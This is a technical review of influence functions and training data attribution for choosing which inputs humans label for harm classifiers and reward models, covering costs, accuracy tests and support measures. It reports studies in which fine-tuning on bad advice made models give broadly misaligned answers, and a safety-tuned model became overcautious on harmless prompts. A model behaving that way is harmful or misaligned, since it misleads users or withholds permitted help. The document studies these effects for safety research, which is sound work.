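*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which describes a competing library, reports tests of influence methods on one B200 GPU with 183 GB of memory. The tests trained every model parameter on 512 short sequences and attributed 64 validation losses. On GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, MAGIC took 1,265 seconds and SOURCE took 846, compared with 17 for the dattri-LLM version of EK-FAC. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, MAGIC ran out of memory and SOURCE took nearly eight hours. Quirke and colleagues used LoRA instead of training every parameter, and ran MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on 130 million tokens.

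Both methods need the developer's own training run, so they cannot trace a downloaded model's original training. This requirement is not a problem for a company that trains its own harm classifier.

### Speed and memory with current libraries

Liu and colleagues also compared the two libraries on four H200 GPUs, using 512-token sequences. The table shows the number of training sequences processed per second, with curvature fitting included in the time.

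| Model parameters | Grad-Dot, dattri-LLM | Grad-Dot, Bergson | EK-FAC, dattri-LLM | EK-FAC, Bergson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 613 | 68.8 | 337 | 2.9 |
| 3 billion | 186 | 43.2 | 116 | 1.0 |
| 14 billion | 49.9 | 24.6 | 38.6 | out of memory |
| 72 billion | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.2 | out of memory |
| 110 billion | 6.9 | 4.9 | 5.6 | out of memory |

The EK-FAC columns are not directly comparable, because dattri-LLM compressed the gradients before fitting the curvature and Bergson used full-size factors. Within dattri-LLM, compression cut EK-FAC on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B from 3,444 seconds and 139 GB to 126 seconds and 40 GB. Quirke and colleagues report that on eight A100 GPUs Bergson can run uncompressed EK-FAC on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and Grad-Dot on models of up to 72 billion.

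At the rates in the table, compressed EK-FAC would process 100,000 sequences in about 43 minutes on a 14-billion-parameter model and in about five hours on the largest model. With compression, using the Hessian adds little to the time needed to compute the gradients.

Using a smaller proxy model would reduce the computation further. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* that a proxy can approximate the target model's attribution scores if both belong to the same architecture family, even when their sizes differ, but that proxies from other families failed to do so.

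### The cost of one labelling round

Suppose a developer has 15,000 labelled examples and a pool of 100,000 candidates. Scoring the candidates by entropy takes one forward pass each. Scoring them by influence takes a forward and a backward pass each, and the same for every labelled example if the method builds its curvature estimate from the whole labelled set. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as a forward pass, so the total with the labelled examples included equals about 345,000 forward passes.

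For a harm classifier with two outcomes, one backward pass is enough to get the gradients for both possible labels, because the gradients for "harmful" and "harmless" are both multiples of the gradient of the logit. Not knowing the label therefore doesn't multiply the computation. The same is true of the two possible answers to a comparison for a reward model.

An ensemble of small heads takes less compute over several rounds. The developer freezes a large network, saves the features it computes for each input, and trains several small classifiers on those features. The features never change, so later rounds need no further passes through the network.

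| Method | First round, in forward passes | Each later round |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a fine-tuned model | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Ensemble of heads on a frozen model | 115,000 | almost none |
| Influence through the trained layers | 345,000 | 345,000 |
| Influence on one linear head of a frozen model | 115,000 | almost none |

These counts leave out retraining, which every method requires. Min and colleagues trained their reward model for four epochs on 15,000 comparisons, or 60,000 forward and backward passes. One round of influence estimates over 115,000 items would take nearly twice as much compute as that training.

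Computing influence after each retraining requires new gradients for both the labelled examples and the pool. Bergson can collect the labelled examples' gradients during training, for about 17% more running time, but the parameters are still changing then. Storage is easier to control. With Min and colleagues' compression, all 115,000 gradients would take 28 GB instead of about 18 TB. Bergson can also discard each candidate's gradient after scoring it, but a developer who wants a varied batch may need to keep the top candidates' gradients to compare them.

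### When the saved labels pay for the compute

Influence saves money if

labels saved × price per label > rounds × extra GPU-hours per round × price per GPU-hour + set-up cost.

The developer should count the labels saved against the best cheap method, which may be entropy or an ensemble rather than random choice.

Min and colleagues needed 0.4 seconds per comparison. At that rate, 115,000 comparisons take 12.8 hours, and five rounds take 64 hours. If all of this is an extra cost and, for illustration, a GPU-hour costs $2 and a label $1, the compute costs $128. Influence-based selection then has to save 128 labels to break even, which is under 3% of the total for a developer who planned to buy 5,000. With uncompressed DataInf, it would have to save about 330. At ten cents per label, even the compressed method would have to save 1,280 labels, or about a quarter of the 5,000.

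Set-up can easily cost more than the computation, and researchers in the survey on active learning named complicated set-up as one of the obstacles. If an engineer spends a week on it at an assumed cost of $4,000, the developer has to save 4,128 of the 5,000 one-dollar labels to break even, which is hardly plausible. With expert labels at $10 each, saving 413 of them, or about 8%, would be enough. Computing influence through a large model's trained layers is therefore easiest to justify when labels are expensive or when several projects can share the set-up.

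A linear head on a frozen model avoids most of both costs. With 4,096 features, the exact Hessian has about 17 million entries and takes up 67 MB, so a developer can invert it directly without the shortcuts above. The estimate then covers only how a new label would change the head, not how fine-tuning would change the features.

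## How accurate influence estimates are on large models

Refitting gave the exact effect of every label in the toy classifier, but on large models researchers have to rely on less complete tests of accuracy, and a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Four tests of accuracy

Leave-one-out retraining is the most direct test of an influence estimate. Researchers retrain the model without one example and compare the change in its output with the estimate.

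The linear datamodeling score (LDS) involves larger changes. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, train a model on each and record the output of interest. They also predict each output from the influence estimates, usually by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation between the measured and predicted values. For M subsets without ties, it equals

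1 − 6 Σ d² / (M(M² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a subset's ranks in the two lists. A score of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the two lists are unrelated. With five subsets, estimates that swap only two neighbours score 0.9. The measured values are normally averages over several training runs, so, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, point out, the LDS tests only how well a method ranks average effects.

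In a retrieval test, researchers take training examples known to have taught the model something and check whether the influence method ranks them near the top.

In the remaining test, researchers remove the top-ranked examples together, retrain, and compare the result with removing the same number at random. This test is the closest to a developer's decision about which labels to buy, because the developer also picks a group by score and needs it to change the model more than a random group would. The match is imperfect because the test removes examples that already have labels, while the developer adds examples whose labels are not yet known.

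Retrieval tests are more relevant to measuring support, since they show whether a method can find the labels behind a prediction. Leave-one-out retraining and the LDS check the influence estimates themselves, but each has a limitation. Leave-one-out retraining measures the effect of a single label, and a developer would normally pay for more than one. The LDS uses random subsets that mix high and low scores, so it provides little evidence about accuracy at the top of the ranking, which is where the developer would choose from.

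### The dispute over fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining on neural networks and judged the estimates fragile and often wrong. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) report in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that the estimates' accuracy in that study depended on the network's width and depth, the penalty on large parameters, the method for computing the inverse-Hessian product and even the test input.

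Bae and colleagues found the same mismatch in neural networks, though not in logistic regression, and split it into five parts:

- Retraining usually starts from random parameters, whereas the estimate describes changes near the trained model. A network has many good solutions, and a fresh start may lead to a different one.
- Damping has the same effect as adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖² to the loss, which holds the parameters near their current values. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
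- The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, but developers often stop earlier.
- The estimate replaces a curved response with a straight line.
- Iterative solvers only approximate the inverse-Hessian product.

The starting point, the damping and the unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch, on tasks from regression to language modelling. For most networks, the errors from the linear approximation and the solver were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions are a good approximation of a different quantity, which they call the proximal Bregman response function. It describes roughly how the model changes if training removes an example while keeping the predictions on other examples and the parameters close to what they were.

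How much this matters for labelling probably depends on how the developer updates the model. Briefly continuing to train the current classifier on new labels is similar to the change the estimate describes, but retraining from the original pretrained network after every round is less so.

The straight-line error can also be large where data are missing. The toy classifier's third message type has no labels. With damping of 0.1, the estimated effect of a harmful label for that type was 5, but solving the damped problem exactly gives a change of about 1.6.

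Grosse and colleagues (2023) also inspected the top-ranked training passages for large language models. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, Grosse's team found that the scores depended more on surface features than on meaning, although larger models produced more abstract matches. A passage can look relevant without having affected the model, so later studies controlled which data the model was trained on.

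### Noise between training runs

Two training runs on the same data produce different models because the initial parameters and the order of the examples are random. *f-INE* (2025) reports that reshuffling the data is enough to change the scores from influence functions, TracIn and TRAK (a method that compresses gradients with random matrices). *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) found moderate changes, with correlations between 0.75 and 0.85 for scores from different random seeds of the same fine-tuned model.

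Noise also affects retraining, the standard against which researchers judge influence estimates. Suppose that runs on identical data vary with standard deviation σ, and that removing one label shifts the average output by δ. With k runs on each dataset, one with the label and one without, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/k). The shift reaches two standard errors only if k is at least 8(σ/δ)². If δ is one hundredth of σ, that takes 80,000 runs on each dataset. If removing a whole group of labels shifts the average by σ, eight runs on each dataset are enough.

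Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe leave-one-out retraining as "not broken, just noisy". A low correlation between an influence estimate and the results of a few retrained models may reflect noise in the training runs more than error in the estimate. In their small experiments, common attribution methods approximated the distribution of retrained models well.

They also prove that if a training run settles into a minimum, the estimate from following training step by step approaches the influence-function estimate plus a component along directions in which the loss is flat. On a small regression task, the two sets of predictions correlated at about 0.9 late in training, and the flat directions had little effect. But the proof assumes that the reweighted example doesn't push the parameters along those flat directions. A label on an input unlike any in the training set may violate this assumption,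 so the theorem gives the least assurance for inputs that the training data covers least.

Average influence can miss a training point's effect on how much predictions vary between training runs. In a one-dimensional example from the same paper, removing one point shifted the average prediction only modestly but greatly increased this variation. A developer who looks only at average influence would undervalue that point, while an ensemble would show the variation directly.

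### Replaying a single run

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, avoided most of the noise by replaying one training run with the same starting parameters and batches. They left an example out of a single update and measured the change in validation loss at the end. They compared this with an estimate that follows the example's push through the rest of the run:

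η ∇ℓ(θ_T)ᵀ [∏ (I − η_t H_t)] g.

Here g is the example's gradient, η is the learning rate (the size of each update) at the step that included it, and ∇ℓ(θ_T) is the gradient of the validation loss at the end of training. Each factor in the product represents one later step, which shrinks the example's effect on the parameters in directions where the loss curves upward.

This formula assumes plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's update and carries momentum from earlier steps. Deng and colleagues derived a version that accounts for AdamW. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each version's estimates and the true changes.

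| Model and training data | Learning rate | Plain gradient steps assumed | AdamW accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error came from treating the effect on the parameters as linear. The error grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left after the example's update. In data-selection tests, choosing examples during training with a short look-ahead often did as well as or better than ranking them all once. This supports the usual practice of rescoring the pool after each labelling round.

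These correlations were measured on an easier problem than the one a developer faces. Leaving an example out of one update in a replay of a fixed run is a much smaller change than never labelling it, and the replay excludes the randomness of a new run.

### Finding the examples that taught the model

Sindlinger and colleagues tested retrieval by training GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that showed a grammatical pattern or connected the two parts of a fact. They kept the test items that only the models trained with those sentences got right. For these items, they counted how many of the ten top-ranked training sentences were of the kind left out of the other models' training data. As a baseline they used BM25, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words.

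The results varied widely. For sentences such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples were correct. The best results reached 51% for word order in questions and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, but only 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself", where BM25 scored 100%. BM25 also matched the best influence method on word order but did worse on the other two patterns and on facts. On facts, influence methods reached 35% in one corpus and 26% in another. Among the influence methods, K-FAC was best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar was best on facts, while gradient similarity without a Hessian was consistently the weakest.

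Many of the "wrong" sentences were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn which pronoun fits "the boy". But for facts, 66% of the top-ranked sentences for the Wikipedia model contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. Scaling every gradient to length one also raised the ranking of fragments such as a place name followed by a date. The study used one random seed for each training set size, so it doesn't show how much these figures vary between runs.

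Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, which the model could have learned only from the planted documents. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of source documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the share that EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding documents that imitated the question's wording reduced TRAK's share to almost zero. BM25 still performed well, partly because the invented names were easy to match.

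Part of the failure comes from the factor 1 − p, which shrinks the gradients of confidently predicted tokens. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by taking the gradient of the log-odds instead of the usual loss. They also averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, because the informative tokens were few and the rest diluted them. Together, these changes raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

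Retrieval tests of influence estimates can conflict with leave-one-out retraining. If fifty documents state the same fact, removing one changes almost nothing, so a low influence score for that document is correct. A retrieval test would still count the low score as an error because the document states the fact.

Yu and colleagues also removed top-ranked documents from another benchmark and retrained the model eight times. With the usual loss, the largest removal lowered factual accuracy by 8% when TRAK ranked the documents, 7% when Grad-Dot did and 30% when EK-FAC did. The log-odds version increased the drop for TRAK to 40%. With both changes, the drop was 23% for Grad-Dot and 46% for EK-FAC.

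### How far the methods agree

In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared twelve methods on 35 models, which they made by fine-tuning each of seven base models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning, produced by a separate model) or shared words.

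Gradient-based and embedding-based rankings of the documents were almost uncorrelated. Even within the gradient family, multiplying by the inverse Hessian changed the order considerably. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Because they fitted the predictor separately for each test example, it could learn to reverse a ranking, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that two methods would select the same documents.

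This suggests that selecting by influence would give people different inputs to label than selecting by distance to labelled data. Schoenegger and Roth measured agreement and did not retrain any models on the selected data, so their results don't show which inputs are better.

### Removing influential data and retraining

Paulo and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which training on bad advice in one narrow area makes a model give harmful answers in others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and another model judged about 45% of its answers to 44 unrelated questions to be misaligned. They then estimated how much each training example contributed, removed a fifth of the data, and retrained the model twelve times for each version.

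Removing the most influential fifth reduced misalignment to about 40%, while removing a random fifth barely changed it. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. The researchers also ranked the examples with WildGuard, an existing harm classifier. Removing the fifth that WildGuard rated most harmful had no significant effect, and removing the fifth it rated least harmful raised misalignment only to about 47%.

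Influence estimates therefore captured something that a direct harm score missed, but removing a fifth of the data eliminated only about a ninth of the misalignment. The ranking was more informative when the researchers trained on separate tenths of the data. Training on the most influential tenth produced misalignment about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth produced misalignment about 20 points lower. When the data was an equal mix of good and bad advice, ranking by WildGuard changed misalignment about as much as ranking by influence.

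EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient cosine similarity, which needs no Hessian. Scores computed on other models generally worked less well for OLMo, and scores from models in the same family did not clearly agree more than scores from different families. These results weaken the case for using a smaller proxy model to save computation.

In a July 2026 post, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee reported that removing targeted examples from OLMo's fine-tuning data often had very little effect on broad habits, such as using bold text or presenting both sides of an issue, though they tried many attribution methods. The finding on bold text is in doubt because a reader of the post ran a quick replication in which removing the bold formatting from the right examples did help.

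In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether such failures come from choosing the wrong examples or from doing the wrong thing to them. They ranked the fine-tuning data of four models by influence on a behaviour, mainly declining to answer unanswerable questions. They took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking, calling the top group "helpful" to the behaviour and the bottom group "harmful". They then deleted each group, doubled its weight or rewrote its responses, and did the same with random examples.

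Deleting and reweighting training examples had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses to encourage or discourage the behaviour had larger and more lasting effects, which were usually stronger than those of rewriting random examples. The table shows a follow-up experiment on safety refusals with OLMo2-7B. The scores come from a benchmark of harmful requests, where higher is safer. The unmodified model scored 0.792.

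| Change to the selected data | Most "helpful" | Most "harmful" | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Selecting examples by influence clearly helped when the rewriting encouraged refusal. When it discouraged refusal, rewriting random examples did almost as much damage on this benchmark as rewriting the best influence-selected ones, though the gap was wider on other benchmarks. The safest version also became overcautious, and its score on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

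Influence functions estimate the effect of changes such as deleting an example or doubling its weight, so these results are evidence against the accuracy of their predictions. The rewriting results suggest that the scores can still identify examples where a different label would affect the model. But Luo and colleagues gave every selected example the same kind of response, whereas honest labels vary, so their experiment doesn't show that correct labels on influential examples would improve a model.

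### Groups of labels

Adding up single-example scores ignores how the labels' effects overlap. In the toy classifier, one new harmful label of type B moves the logit by an estimated 0.5, so the estimate for ten is 5, but refitting with all ten moves it by only ln(12/2) ≈ 1.8. A Newton step that includes the curvature of all ten labels gives 1.4, which is much closer. For ten new harmful labels of type A, the summed estimate is 0.2 and refitting gives 0.18. As with single labels, the error from adding up scores is largest for the type with the fewest labels.

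Influence estimates can also understate the effect of removing labels. The estimated effect of removing both harmful labels of type B is a drop of 1 in the logit. But only harmless labels then remain, so without a regulariser the logit falls without limit. Leave-one-out retraining would not reveal this, because one harmful label always remains and keeps the logit finite.

Large datasets contain many such overlaps. The fifty documents that state one of Yu and colleagues' invented facts matter a lot together but little individually. Paulo and colleagues also note that their scores can't show interactions between types of example. A developer who buys labels in batches has to estimate the whole batch's effect, or at least rescore the remaining inputs after each choice.

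### Influence on a concept

An influence estimate for one output can reflect incidental wording. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's violent advice about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence estimates for that output pointed to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and cooking.

Their alternative uses a direction v in the model's internal activations that represents a concept, such as "evil". They replace the loss on the output with v · a(x), which measures how strongly that concept is present when the model processes x. The estimate keeps its usual form, ∇(v · a(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ g, and ranks training examples by their effect on the concept. For the revenge advice, it identified examples about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

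Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets that were half harmless and half misaligned, removed the highest-ranked examples and retrained. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence on all four. It also did better when they removed whole groups of examples, which they formed using a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates a model's activations into recognisable features. The grouping combines individual scores, so it doesn't correct for overlap between examples.

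Simpler versions need no Hessian. A "vector filter" multiplies each training example's activations by v. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds. Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds and ordinary influence took 1,161, both excluding the time to prepare the Hessian. The filter sometimes failed when the training data bore little resemblance to the behaviour, for example when mistakes in mathematics problems made a model more "evil".

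On real conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, the vector filter did best overall. Fine-tuning on all the data raised an instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and an "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that the filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" score of 0.8.

A developer who knows that a classifier handles harassment badly could use such a direction to find related examples. The method is less suited to finding gaps the developer doesn't know about, because someone has to name the concept first.

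### Whether classifiers and reward models are an easier case

Harm classifiers and reward models are usually fine-tuned from a pretrained network, and several of the problems above should be smaller for them. A harm classifier has one loss per text and a reward model has one per comparison, so uninformative tokens can't dilute the score as they do when a loss averages over a document. Sindlinger and colleagues needed to compare a correct sentence with an incorrect one to recover some patterns, but a classifier's logit already compares harmful with harmless, and a reward model already compares two responses.

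The case for trusting influence estimates is strongest for a linear head on a frozen network because, with a regulariser, this is the kind of logistic regression on which they closely matched retraining. Their accuracy still depends on the amount of data. With 4,096 features and 15,000 labels, there are about 0.27 parameters per label. If Rubinstein and Hopkins's result for normally distributed features carries over, the relative error in the estimated influence of one label could be around 27% without a regulariser.

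Influence estimates can be unreliable even for fine-tuning when training also changes the network. Yu and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, and Rosser and Lee all found weak results on fine-tuned models. Deng and colleagues found the estimates less accurate for fine-tuned Llama than for GPT-2 in continued pretraining, though the models, data and learning rates differed. A prediction may also depend on what the network learned in pretraining, which influence scores for the labelled data don't measure.

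None of these studies checked their influence scores by retraining a harm classifier or a reward model. Schoenegger and Roth tested only text generation and say that results may differ on simpler classification tasks.

Developers can check the accuracy of influence estimates themselves, because fine-tuning runs are short. For a reward model like Min and colleagues', one could remove the top-ranked fifth of 15,000 comparisons, train twelve times, and compare the results with twelve runs that each leave out a random fifth. At four epochs each, the 24 runs would need about 1.15 million forward and backward passes. Min and colleagues needed 0.4 seconds per comparison to compute gradients. At that speed, the runs would take about 128 GPU-hours and cost $256 at the illustrative price of $2 an hour. A clear difference between the two sets of runs would show that the ranking is informative about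 existing labels, but the developer would still have to test it on new ones.

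## Measuring how well the labelled data support a prediction

Influence estimates describe the effect of one label at a time. To choose what humans label next, a developer needs one number per input that measures how tightly all the labels together constrain the model's prediction on it.

### Leverage

Let ∇f(x) be the gradient of the model's output on input x. For a harm classifier the output is the logit, and for a reward model it is the difference between two responses' scores. The leverage of x is

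∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f(x),

where H is the Hessian of the summed loss. This has the same form as an influence estimate, except that the input's own gradient appears on both sides. It needs no label for x. If a person later labels x, the estimated change in its logit is the leverage times (y − p), where y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Leverage therefore measures how far a label on an input would move the prediction on that same input.

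In the toy classifier, types A and B both have an entropy of 1 bit, but A's leverage is 1/25 = 0.04 and B's is 1/1 = 1. Multiplying each leverage by 0.5 gives the earlier influence estimates of 0.02 and 0.5.

Leverage is also an estimate of variance. Suppose the loss is a negative log-likelihood, as it is for both kinds of model here. In Bayesian statistics, the probability of a parameter setting, given the data, is then proportional to e raised to minus the total loss, with any regulariser acting as a prior belief about the parameters. The Laplace approximation replaces the loss near the trained parameters with a parabola of the same curvature:

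loss(θ) ≈ loss(θ̂) + ½(θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂).

This turns the distribution into a bell curve centred on θ̂ with covariance H⁻¹. If the output is also roughly linear in the parameters, its variance is the gradient times the covariance times the gradient, which is the leverage. *Detecting Extrapolation with Local Ensembles* (Madras, Atwood and D'Amour, 2019) gives this formula and traces it to work by David MacKay in 1992.

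For type A, the standard deviation of the logit is √0.04 = 0.2, so a 95% range for the probability of harm is 40% to 60%. For type B, the standard deviation is 1 and the range is 12% to 88%. These ranges cover only models close to the trained one. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) calls the approximation a pragmatic, local estimate, because the full distribution may have several separate peaks.

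Leverage can mislead on confident predictions unless the developer converts it to probabilities. Suppose people marked 99 of 100 messages of some type as harmful. Each label then adds only 0.0099 to the Hessian, so the leverage is 1.01, about the same as for type B with its four labels. But the 95% range for the probability is narrow, from 93% to 99.9%. Using the gradient of the probability instead of the logit can make the score too low. That gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which shrinks the score for every confident prediction, including those with very few labels supporting them.

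### Inputs that no label constrains

The toy classifier's third type, C, has no labels, so its leverage depends only on the damping. The leverage is 10 when damping is 0.1 and 100 when damping is 0.01.

The damping constant can also change which input ranks first. If a message activates type C's parameter at only a fifth of the usual strength, its leverage is 0.2² divided by the damping, which is 0.4 with damping of 0.1 and 4 with damping of 0.01. Type B's leverage is 0.91 and 0.99 at those same values. Reducing the damping from 0.1 to 0.01 would therefore change the message a person sees first from type B to type C.

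Very strong damping removes most of the differences between types. At a damping of 100, the three types score 0.0080, 0.0099 and 0.0100. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, argue that something similar happens in large networks, where most directions in parameter space have almost no curvature. Damping then dominates the inverse Hessian, and leverage becomes roughly proportional to the squared length of the gradient. That length reflects how sensitive the output is to the parameters and doesn't directly measure how many labels support the prediction for an input.

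In Bayesian terms, damping is the precision of the prior. *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning* (2022) reports that this setting strongly affects the estimated variance and that the right value can't be known in advance. The usual automatic method picks the value under which the training data are most probable, but Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, show that the result depends on how training happened to scale the weights. In networks built from rectified linear units, multiplying the weights entering a unit by any positive number and dividing the weights leaving it by the same number doesn't change any prediction, but it does change the damping that the method picks. In their formula for a network with one hidden unit, with the data term set to 1, the chosen damping is 0.41 if both weights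 are 1, and 0.11 if they are 3 and 1/3. Pal and Rai solve this by first rescaling the network to a standard form, which makes the result consistent but doesn't add evidence about inputs that nobody has labelled.

The damping that makes influence estimates most accurate isn't necessarily the right one for measuring support either. In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the linear datamodeling score of one influence method, and that the best settings for attribution methods varied with the dataset and model. They developed a way to choose the damping without retraining, but their analysis assumes the test inputs resemble the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that weaker damping lowers a network's confidence far from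 the training data, up to a limit.

Madras and colleagues avoid dividing by small curvatures by removing the directions in which the loss curves most from an input's gradient and measuring the length of what remains. A long remainder means that the model could change its prediction on this input while fitting the training data almost equally well. The developer still has to decide how many directions to remove. In the toy classifier, removing one direction gives types B and C a score of 1 each, and removing two leaves only type C with a score above zero.

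A simpler adjustment divides the leverage by its value with no labels, which is the gradient's squared length divided by the damping. This ratio is 1 for type C at any damping, and also for the message that activates it weakly. For type B the ratio is 0.09 with damping of 0.1 and 0.01 with damping of 0.01, so it still depends on the damping for inputs that have some labels. In a large network nearly every input may score close to 1, for the reason Grünefeld and colleagues give.

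### Other measures of support

The table applies the main alternatives to the toy classifier, assuming that type C's logit starts at zero.

| Measure | Type A (100 labels) | Type B (4 labels) | Type C (no labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Leverage | 0.04 | 1 | 10 or 100, depending on damping |
| Total influence on the logit | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Effective number of labels | 100 | 4 | undefined |
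| Removals needed to flip the prediction | 1 | 1 | impossible |
| Disagreement between random starts | 0 | 0 | depends on the starts |
| Distance to the nearest labelled example | 0 | 0 | above 0 |

**Total influence and concentration.** Total influence is the sum of the absolute influence of every label on one prediction. Each type-A label moves the logit by 0.02 and each type-B label by 0.5, so both totals are 2, but the influence is more concentrated in B. The effective number of labels behind the prediction is (Σ|I|)²/ΣI², where I is the influence of one label. It is 100 for A and 4 for B. The sum of squares, ΣI², equals the leverage for both types, but it is a poor substitute for leverage because it is zero for type C, which would make the least supported prediction look the most secure. Madras and colleagues warn that influence-based variance estimates, like the Laplace formula, fail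 when the data leave a prediction undetermined.

A prediction is fragile if removing a few training examples would flip it. If people marked 60 of 100 messages as harmful, the classifier puts the chance of harm at 60%, and you would have to remove 21 of the harmful examples to bring it below 50%. If they marked three of four as harmful, the classifier is more confident, at 75%, but you would have to remove only three examples to flip its prediction.

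Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, used influence estimates to search for small sets of training examples whose removal would flip a prediction made by a regularised logistic regression. Their first algorithm ranked the training examples by influence on the prediction and removed them in order until the summed estimates moved the prediction across the classification threshold. A second algorithm then updated the parameters with a Newton step and searched for a smaller set. For hate speech, with features from the language model BERT, the second algorithm reduced the average set from 546 examples to 239. It found a set for 53% of test examples, and retraining without that set flipped the prediction for 44%. Across their datasets, some confident predictions depended on only a few training examples.

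The number of removals needed to flip a prediction also depends on how close the prediction is to the threshold. Type A needs only one removal despite its 100 labels, because its prediction is exactly 50%. When a search finds no set of labels whose removal flips the prediction, the prediction may be very well supported or, like type C's, may not depend on the labels at all.

For neural networks, influence estimates can greatly overstate how many training examples must be removed to change a prediction. *Datamodels* (2022) describes a method that uses more compute. It trains many models on random subsets of the data and learns to predict the output from which examples were included. In a test on 300 CIFAR-10 test images, 20% would each be misclassified after removing fewer than 40 training images chosen for that test image. The estimates from methods that use less compute, including influence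 functions and distance between features, were above 600.

The usual way to use **ensemble disagreement** with reward models is to pick the comparison on which the models' predicted preferences vary most (Zhou and Biyik, 2026, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*). *RewardUQ* (2026) measures disagreement in an ensemble of small heads on one pretrained network by the standard deviation of the heads' scores.

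In the toy classifier, every model trained on the same labels reaches the same answer for types A and B, so varying the random starting values can't distinguish 100 labels from four. Training each model on a different random sample of the labels would. For type C, the parameter never moves from its starting value, so the models' disagreement depends on how widely the developer spread those values, which is the ensemble version of the damping problem. Networks with more complex losses can reach different answers from the same data, and leverage-like scores partly track how much those networks' predictions vary. On four small tabular datasets, Madras and colleagues found correlations of 0.50 to 0.87 between their score and the standard deviation of 20 networks' predictions.

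**Distance to labelled data.** The distance to the nearest labelled example is zero for both A and B, since it ignores how many labels lie nearby. Leverage is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the data relative to the data's spread in that direction. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) writes the Laplace variance as a distance of this kind. For a linear head on a frozen network, leverage and a well-chosen distance may therefore rank inputs similarly.

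### Tests on errors and unfamiliar inputs

A support score is useful to a developer if it ranks wrong predictions, or inputs unlike the training data, above the rest. Researchers usually report the AUC, the chance that the score ranks a randomly chosen one of these cases above a randomly chosen other case. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

Madras and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of celebrities in which two attributes always matched (for example, every man wore glasses and no woman did). The classifiers misclassified 1% to 6% of new photographs that kept the pattern and 90% to 98% of those that broke it. The table shows the AUC for detecting photographs that broke the pattern.

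| Score | Male, glasses | Male, hat | Attractive, glasses | Attractive, hat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low model confidence | 0.738 | 0.677 | 0.461 | 0.433 |
| Best nearest-neighbour distance | 0.589 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 0.547 |
| Their score, gradient of the loss | 0.770 | 0.684 | 0.454 | 0.456 |
| Their score, gradient of the prediction | 0.364 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.582 |

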